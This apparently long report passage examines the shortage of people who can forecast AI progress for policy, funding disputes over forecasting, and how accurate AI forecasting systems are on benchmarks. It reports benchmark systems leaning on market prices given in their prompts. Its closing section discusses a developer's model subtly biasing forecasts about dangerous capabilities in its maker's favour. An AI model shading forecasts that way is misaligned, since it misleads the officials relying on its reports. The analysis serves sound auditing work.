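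Analysts may still ignore forecasts. In Samotin and colleagues' interviews, 60% favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to meet the requirement without changing how they worked. Many interviewees preferred a powerful sponsor, such as an under-secretary with a budget, because analysts would use forecasts if someone important asked for them. A sponsor can get results quickly but may leave after an election, and the next official may not care about forecasts. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes adding forecasting to the methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. That would threaten fewer careers and depend less on one sponsor, but it would require analysts who can make forecasts, or at least tell good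 ones from bad ones.

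## Why few people in AI policy can forecast AI progress

Using forecasts to advise on AI policy takes four skills that people usually learn in different jobs. An adviser has to understand how companies train and test AI models, build statistical models, judge how far to trust the results, and know how officials will make the decision. All four skills matter when a government sets a compute threshold, such as the one in the EU's AI Act.

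### What goes wrong with a compute threshold

Suppose a ministry wants safety rules for the four leading AI developers, and the law will take two years to come into force. The figures in this table are invented:

| Training compute, as a share of the largest model's | Developers with a model at least this large |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 4 |
| 1/25 | 10 |
| 1/125 | 25 |

An adviser who can't model growth might recommend that a law set its threshold at a fifth of the largest model's compute, because that covers the right four developers today. But if every developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, the law will cover 25 developers on the day it takes effect. The threshold has to be 25 times higher to cover only four.

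An adviser who can fit a trend but has never had her forecasts scored may trust the trend too much. She could take Epoch AI's 90% interval for past growth, fourfold to sixfold a year, and tell the minister that the right multiplier is 90% likely to lie between 16 and 36. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in Epoch AI's measurement of past growth, not the chance that growth will slow, for instance because training runs can't get much longer. If growth slowed to 3.6-fold a year, the right multiplier would be 13, and a threshold raised 25-fold would probably miss some of the four companies.

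Someone without technical knowledge could get the number of developers right and still leave dangerous models outside the law. The higher threshold is five times the compute of today's largest model. If better algorithms triple the effective compute from the same hardware use each year, then in two years a model just below the threshold could have 45 times the effective compute of today's largest. To cover every model as capable as today's best by then, the threshold would have to fall to about a ninth of the compute of today's largest model.

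Choosing between those aims is a political decision, and an adviser who doesn't know how ministers decide may give them one number without mentioning the choice. Ministers would also need to know whether a regulator could change the threshold later without a new law. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the organisation might estimate how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that the threshold must rise if the law is to stay narrow, but it does not recommend policies, so someone else has to.

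### How scarce the combination is

Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers know the technology but lack forecasting expertise, while superforecasters have the expertise but don't know the technology. If one in five people in AI policy had each of the four abilities, and having one made a person no more likely to have another, only one person in 625 would have all four. But a team of ten chosen at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one person with each ability. A ministry can therefore do much better by putting the right people together than by searching for one adviser with all four abilities.

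*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 489 full-time staff at 45 organisations that do non-technical work on AI safety, such as policy, governance and advocacy. If one in five of these staff had each ability, and having one ability made no other more likely, fewer than one person would have all four. The true number may be higher, since people who can train models are more likely than others to know statistics. The field is also growing. More than 300 researchers now list AI governance as a subject on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022.

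The specialist groups are small. A job board's profile of Epoch AI lists 30 employees, and some of its staff build software rather than make forecasts. Forethought, an AI strategy research group, planned in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to have 13 to 16 full-time staff in 2026. Sarma and colleagues contrast the field with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups and national agencies have refined their models over decades.

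None of these figures measures how many people can forecast AI progress, and none covers civil servants. Job titles don't help much, because an official who projects training compute may have the title of economist or policy adviser. Researchers have done better at counting the people who build AI. CSET, the Georgetown centre that started Foretell, used a machine-learning classifier to find about 1.6 million American job advertisements for AI development posted since 2010. Researchers could use the same method to count advertisements for jobs that require forecasting skills.

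People with mixed skills were already scarce in 2023. Interviews that year with a small number of AI governance employers found high demand for people who could weigh the merits of a policy and also work out how a particular institution would carry it out, but few people could do both. Technical researchers who could turn a vague question into a precise one were also in short supply. The same year, a writer complained that three organisations had dropped their summer research programmes, leaving newcomers fewer ways to enter AI strategy, governance and forecasting.

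### Pay, credentials and training

Forecasting does not seem to pay worse than other policy research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Research Analyst and Senior Research Analyst* advertisement offers $70,000 to $130,000. Brookings, a Washington think tank, offered $60,000 to $66,000 in its *Research Analyst* advertisement (2026), though the Forecasting Research Institute's range also covers more senior staff.

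An analyst's decision to retrain as a forecaster may depend more on how many forecasting jobs there are than on what they pay. Suppose she earns $63,000, takes a year off to learn forecasting, and could then earn $100,000. She would lose $63,000 in salary, then gain $37,000 a year, or $185,000 over five years. Retraining is a good investment if she is sure of a job, but on average it loses money if her chance of getting one is below 34%. With so few employers, she has good reason to doubt that she will get one.

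Competing offers matter more for people who can already train AI models or build statistical models. In the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a grant-maker at the charity Founders Pledge doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 63% and one of 65%. The grant-maker accepted that finance could profit from such a small gain in accuracy, so a trading firm can afford to pay more for it than a ministry can. But Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that public bodies can still hire when other employers pay more.

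Employers also have trouble recognising a good forecaster, who needs a long scored record to prove their skill because they can't show a degree as an economist can. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Lifland writes that some people cite Ryan Greenblatt's second place and Ajeya Cotra's third place in AI Digest's 2025 survey as a reason to listen to them. He values both forecasters' views, but almost entirely for other reasons, because the survey had so few questions. Rankings like this already serve as informal credentials among people who follow AI forecasting, but a ministry's personnel department is unlikely to have heard of them.

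Newcomers can build a career in AI policy without a forecasting record. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute among the places its programme alumni went. The employers interviewed in 2023 wanted people who could write well, weigh evidence and produce a memo quickly, and they did not list a scored forecasting record. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's *Strategy Fellow* advertisement describes a one-hour work test, a paid writing trial of five to ten hours and several interviews. Testing writing makes sense for a strategy post, but a candidate could pass this process without ever having stated a probability.

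People who train only in policy learn to argue without having their forecasts scored. Forecasting contests do score forecasts, but someone who trains only on contest platforms may never learn to explain a number to a minister. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, a 2024 post from the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that forecasters' reasons and models are often more valuable than their final numbers, but that most of this value is lost.

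### Feedback, private data and one large funder

Nobody can have a track record of forecasting AGI yet, but an adviser on compute thresholds can check within a year or so whether training compute grew as she forecast, and benchmark forecasts can be checked just as quickly. Slow feedback is therefore a better explanation for the lack of proven AGI forecasters than for the lack of people who can forecast next year's models. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use results from its LEAP panel to identify the best AI forecasters.

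Lack of access to private data hinders good forecasts more than it hinders training new forecasters. Sarma and colleagues say the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity measures and logs of code changes, belongs to AI companies. To use it, an outsider must win a company's trust, as METR did with Anthropic, or take a job there. Close ties to a company can damage a forecaster's independence. OpenAI paid for the development of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. But newcomers can learn to project compute or benchmark scores from Epoch AI's public databases, without any company's help.

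The field's dependence on one funder is easier to measure. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million, or 96% of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* records grants of $10.08 million to that institute over three years, awarded in February 2025. Across AI safety, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 donations at $400 million and Longview Philanthropy's at $60 million.

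In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which closed on 30 March. It had offered $8 million to $10 million in its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that forecast or support sound reasoning, but now expected to support fewer projects than planned.

But Coefficient Giving still supports AI forecasting through what it calls key forecasting grants from its other funds. In October it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, almost half of the total funding Epoch AI lists from it. *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, shows that in March the funder was also still inviting applications for training funding, covering fellowships, internships and courses on subjects including forecasting.

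So a general lack of money does not explain why there are so few forecasters, though insecure funding may explain more of the shortage. The typical project under the February call would have lasted between six months and two years, which is little time to train someone and then find out whether she forecasts well. A change in one foundation's funding decisions could also affect most of her potential employers.

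### The 2026 funding dispute

Marcus Abramovitch, a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimated philanthropic spending on forecasting at close to $100 million and wants donors to stop funding it. He works at the AI company Mechanize and makes charitable grants. He notes that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

He argues that forecasting's supporters started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it, as blockchain enthusiasts did. He thinks donors can reasonably back long shots but should drop the ones that fail, and that forecasting should by now have produced results comparable to the roughly 200,000 lives he says a malaria charity has saved. He thinks forecasting keeps its funding because it is an enjoyable game that has become part of the culture of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations.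 If forecasts were valuable, he adds, most of the money would go to teams that answer important questions rather than to platforms and tools.

Josh Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, gave the examples of influence described earlier, most of them confidential. He also said that the institute was just over three years old, that the International AI Safety Report cites its work, and that it has briefed the US Congressional Budget Office. He compares it to think tanks and research groups such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are too widely spread to trace to single decisions. With billions of dollars going into AI policy, he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small share on finding out whose expectations are sound.

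Rosenberg also conceded that the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream" he had for it. Typical experts and superforecasters have underwhelmed him at forecasting AI capabilities, and he wishes his institute could say which experts to trust. He also acknowledged that forecasts work best alongside detailed research that explains the arguments, but that such research doesn't exist on most major topics.

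Citations and briefings show that people have seen the institute's work, but not that anyone decided differently because of it. Abramovitch is right to ask for more, but secrecy makes the lack of public results weaker evidence than he suggests. Suppose an institute can talk publicly about 40% of the decisions it changes. If it has changed one decision, there is a 60% chance the public never hears of it. If it has changed ten, and different clients decide independently what to keep secret, the chance that none becomes public is only 0.6%. Confidentiality can therefore hide a few successes, but it is unlikely to hide every one of a large number unless all the clients follow similar rules.

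The $100 million is a rough figure. Abramovitch had counted millions for the Swift Centre, but accepted its correction that it had received no such sum and had earned most of its income from clients. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. Another participant estimated that forecasting gets perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and other long-term causes, and thought that reaching even this figure required counting METR and *AI 2027*.

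Several of Abramovitch's critics agree with part of his case. The Swift Centre's representative thinks forecasting has probably had too much money and that most of it was misspent on platforms and research. Lifland also doubts the record of forecasts that merely combine many people's quick estimates, and prefers work such as *AI 2027* that offers new ways of thinking about a problem. He spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition of his own AI survey, and called running it a borderline decision.

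Abramovitch thinks donors have given forecasting a fair test, but the Swift Centre thinks they never paid for the part that matters, which is helping officials and companies use forecasts in real decisions. If the Swift Centre is right, the $100 million is evidence against building more platforms, but we can learn little from it about what a forecaster could achieve inside a ministry.

Abramovitch also suggests that a decision-maker could just ask three smart people. A researcher who studies forecasts of social science experiments replied that this is also forecasting, and that research shows how to do it better. In her team's data, averaging people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by about 60%, leaving 16% of the original. Averaging even five forecasts gives much of the benefit of averaging. If results like these hold for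 AI, a ministry could get good judgments from a handful of ordinary staff, as long as one of them knew how to combine their answers.

### Too few people or too few posts?

A shortage of forecasters would lead employers to leave posts unfilled and raise pay, while a shortage of posts would leave good forecasters doing other work. The evidence suggests there are too few posts for people who offer only calibrated judgment. RAND hired six of the thousands of people who forecast for the RAND Forecasting Initiative and its predecessors.

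Private employers have behaved much like governments. The founder of two forecasting software companies says they have worked with more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks since 2006, and that no client cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. He says clients left because too few employees took part or senior managers ignored the results. He has an obvious reason to blame his customers rather than his product, but his account fits what happened to the government platforms.

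The Founders Pledge grant-maker takes forecasters' modest pay as a sign that their work is not yet very useful. Employers may also be unable to tell good forecasters from bad ones, and so won't pay more for good ones. A better credential would help if that is the reason, but not if the work isn't very useful.

People who combine forecasting with technical and policy knowledge may be scarce even where officials want them. The Swift Centre says it is advising a British minister's team on a central policy and was about to second someone to an influential decision-making committee. Epoch AI lists consultations for the British technology ministry and the EU's AI Office. These governments are buying expertise one project at a time. A consultant can help set a threshold, but governments also need staff who will notice a year later that it should change.

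A lack of posts and a lack of people can each cause the other. Analysts won't retrain for jobs that don't exist, and a ministry won't create a job it doubts it can fill. A ministry could cheaply test whether suitable people exist by advertising one post and giving every applicant the threshold problem as a work test. If several applicants did it well, the ministry would know that it had only lacked a post. If none did, it could train its own forecasters by pairing a policy adviser with a statistician who knows how models are trained and scoring their forecasts every year.

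## AI systems as forecasters

A ministry that can't hire a forecaster can now buy forecasts from an AI system for a few dollars each. Language models in 2023 often did no better than chance, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). The best systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on questions that close within months. Researchers know much less about how accurate these systems are on the questions that matter most to AI policy.

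### From a question to a probability

An AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that takes it through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one such system, built by Cassi AI. If a ministry asked whether any model will score 90% on a certain coding benchmark by the end of the year, the system would first break this into smaller questions and search queries, perhaps about the current best score and planned releases. It would fetch recent pages, drop the irrelevant and outdated ones, and pass the rest to several language models, which would write out their reasons and give probabilities. Another model would then analyse the reasons and produce the final probability.

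Metaculus runs 65 simpler bots to compare the underlying models. A typical bot searches the internet, runs the same 30-line prompt five times and combines the answers. The prompt contains questions about how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how the event could happen or fail to happen. It also contains a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, so the status quo deserves extra weight.

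Repeated runs help because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If five runs give 35%, 40%, 40%, 50% and 70%, the median is 40%, and the 70% run has little effect on it. A developer can also correct the result using the system's record. Suppose events that it gave a 90% chance happened only 80% of the time. The log-odds of 80% are 0.63 times those of 90%, so the developer does the reverse of extremizing and multiplies the log-odds of each new forecast by 0.63, which turns a raw 95% into 87%.

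### Two tests on future events

Developers can easily test a system on past events, but the outcomes may be in its training data or turn up in its searches. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, but on questions whose outcomes were already known. Epoch AI notes that ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, avoids this problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

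Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human scores date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a single set of questions. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, so a system matches them if it beats the market by 0.017 on today's questions. This method assumes that the market is as easy to beat now as it was then.

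Metaculus keeps its human comparison up to date. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers about a hundred of the same questions as the bots. The Pros have three days for each question and can discuss it, while the bots get the last hour and a half and can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared ones. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

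100 × ln(bots' probability of what happened / Pros' probability of what happened)

If an event happens after the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the bots score −9.5.

### How close the systems have come

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests therefore did not detect a difference in accuracy, but noise could have hidden a real one. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no system had done before.

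The latest Metaculus results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
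| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The last interval is calculated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.3 means 0.3% less. The summer interval is still consistent with a real lead of about six points for either the bots or the Pros. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

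Larger teams of bots did worse. All 274 together scored −12.1, partly because most were weaker than the top ten. Bots also tend to make the same mistakes because many use the same models. In the spring, the ten best bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5. If the errors of ten bots have a correlation of 0.7, together they provide only as much information as 1.4 independent bots.

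Many people had expected parity later. Shortly before the Forecasting Research Institute updated its benchmark in late 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that parity would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in early 2026 the LEAP panel's median dates for AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Many respondents thought the milestone would mean little, partly because developers can enter so many systems that one would eventually beat the score by luck. People who extrapolated the trend had expected AI to overtake the best forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

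Forecasters disagree about how much further AI systems can improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because too much of it depends on chance. Daniel Reeves, in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, also warns against extrapolating the trend. A 2010 study he co-wrote found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on film revenues. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues deliberately keep games unpredictable. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. He roughly estimates that if a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, the best possible systems would give it 54% to 62%.

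### The price in the prompt

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, responded to the July announcement with *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human baseline was two years old and came from people who mostly worked without the teams and frequent updates that superforecasters normally use. It also cited the Pros' large lead in Metaculus's tournaments, but that lead has since disappeared in the 2026 results, even though the Pros could confer. The Forecasting Research Institute had acknowledged the age of its baseline and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects a similar round to produce a newer baseline with the same design problems.

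Its other objection was that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A high correlation proves little by itself, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster will be close to the market on those.

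In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the price in its prompt unchanged. On ForecastBench's index, answering 50% every time scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
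| Superforecasters' median, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Nearly all of the basic models' skill came from the market price, and they would have been more accurate if they had copied it exactly. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate once he corrected for the number of tests.

These counts put the entries at a somewhat unfair disadvantage, because the tests used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than they would have by copying the older price. About a quarter did better, some perhaps by luck.

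Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when each was tested alone. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the point of comparison. But the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it led on many of the same questions, so it may have been singled out partly because of luck.

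The superforecasters also had the market price, and some of them used it in their reasoning, but they seem to have added more information to it than ordinary models do. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as leading models, which added almost none. The paper appeared in June, before Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on market questions.

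Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before a rate cut in September 2025, superforecasters gave the cut a 100% chance, while the market probability was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that decision was better by only 0.006, so it would take many such cases to demonstrate an advantage.

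### Separating copying from judgment

A ministry can look up a market price for free, and most of its own questions have no market. It therefore needs to know how well a system forecasts without a price to lean on. Let m be the price, f the system's forecast and x the outcome, coded 1 or 0. The system's gain over copying, in Brier score, is

(m − x)² − (f − x)² = 2(f − m)(x − m) − (f − m)²

A system that copies the market price gains nothing over it. Suppose the price is 40% on each of 100 questions and the system says 50%. If 50 of the events happen, the system gains 0.01 per question. If 45 happen, it gains nothing, and if 40 happen, it loses 0.01 per question. To beat the price, a system must differ from it in the right direction and by about the right amount.

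This formula shows whether a system adds anything to the price, but a system that copied the price and one that reached the same figure through its own research would both get zero. An organiser could tell them apart by showing the true price on a random half of the questions and a price 20 points too high on the others. If forecasts on the altered questions were 18 points higher on average, the system would be putting about 90% of its weight on the price. If they were two points higher, it would be relying mostly on its own research. The organiser would have to remove market pages from the search results so that the system couldn't look up the true price.

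A simpler approach is to withhold the market price. In FutureEval, the bots can't copy the Pros' forecasts, although they may find prices for similar questions elsewhere. The bots' near-parity with the Pros is therefore better evidence of judgment than the market scores on ForecastBench.

### Questions about AI, distant dates and policies

Matching superforecasters is weak evidence that an AI system can forecast AI progress well, because Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress the most. AI systems seem to underestimate it too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI announced a solution. A prompt like Metaculus's, which tells the model that the world changes slowly, would encourage this kind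 of error. A ministry could ask the system to extend the measured trend first and then justify any departure from it.

AI systems have no track record on long-range forecasts, because FutureEval's questions close within months. Testing them on old long-range questions doesn't work, because today's models were trained on text that reveals the outcomes. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2000 and ask it about 2025, but it would have far less training data than a modern model, so its errors might be a poor guide to those of today's systems.

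Policy questions pose another difficulty when they are conditional. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a minister. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will prove dangerous in the next few years, and that legislators are more likely to pass a licensing law if it does. Suppose also that the law halves the risk of a disaster whether or not AI proves dangerous.

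| | AI proves dangerous (20%) | AI proves mild (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of disaster with the law | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of disaster without it | 20% | 2% |

The chance of disaster is 7% if the law passes and 2.9% if it doesn't. The law looks harmful because legislators mostly pass it when the danger is already high. To find its effect, the ministry should keep the 20% and 80% weights fixed, which gives a 2.8% chance of disaster with the law and 5.6% without it.

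An AI system could make this calculation with many more background facts than a human panel would have the patience for, since just ten yes/no facts produce 1,024 combinations. The answer will still be wrong if the list omits a fact that affects both the law and the risk. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to check how well systems do this. In the game, unlike with a real law, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

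### What this does for the shortage

Human superforecasters can take weeks and charge thousands of dollars for a forecast. Alexander paid $8 to ask FutureSearch's system whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. Five minutes later, it put the chance at 7% and cited 212 sources. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. At $8 per forecast, a ministry could update forty forecasts every week for under $17,000 a year, much less than an analyst's salary.

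Cheap AI systems help least with the scarcest skills, because they supply calibrated judgment, which was already the easiest to find of the four skills an adviser needs. In the compute threshold example, a system could estimate how many developers a law would cover, but someone who understands both AI and how ministers make decisions would still have to explain the political choice behind the law. Automation could even make such people scarcer, because analysts learn to forecast by answering short questions and seeing their scores, and a ministry that buys the answers from an AI system may stop giving its staff that practice.

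de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, expects the harder problem to be working out how to use the forecasts. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the technology, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He changed his mind partly because a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He also lists faults that a person should look for: systems can't open some web pages, are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

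An official is unlikely to check all 212 sources, but could ask which three moved the estimate most, read those, and rerun the question without them. Outsiders can also check a forecast if its reasons are published. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with each system's reasons, alongside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community.

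An official also has to decide when to overrule the system, and answer for it if she is wrong. When Alexander asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his own movement supports, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his views. An official would be less tempted to do the same if, before seeing a system's answers, she wrote down which kinds of question she would trust it on.

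### When a developer's model forecasts its own industry

Google DeepMind and xAI enter forecasting systems on ForecastBench and also sell the technology that AI policy is meant to govern. If a ministry asked one of these companies' models how likely a dangerous capability was to arrive by 2029, a low estimate could help the company avoid regulation. The company could also attract investors if its model gave high odds of commercial progress. The documents and feedback used in training could bias the model's answers in either of these ways without the company intending it or anyone noticing.

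A small bias in a model's forecasts could change a decision and be almost impossible to prove. Suppose a ministry prepares for any threat with more than a 10% chance, and a model's forecast is 9% whenever the true figure is 12%. An auditor would need about 800 independent questions of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. Questions about AI are rarely independent, and few of those about dangerous abilities have known outcomes yet.

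Buying forecasts from an independent company may not solve the problem, since the company may use the same developer's model. A ministry that asked ten of the leading bots about OpenAI's next release might get ten answers that all relied largely on OpenAI's own models. The ministry could require suppliers to name the models they use, put the same question to models from several developers and to one that it runs on its own computers, and ask a person with no stake in any of them to explain the differences.
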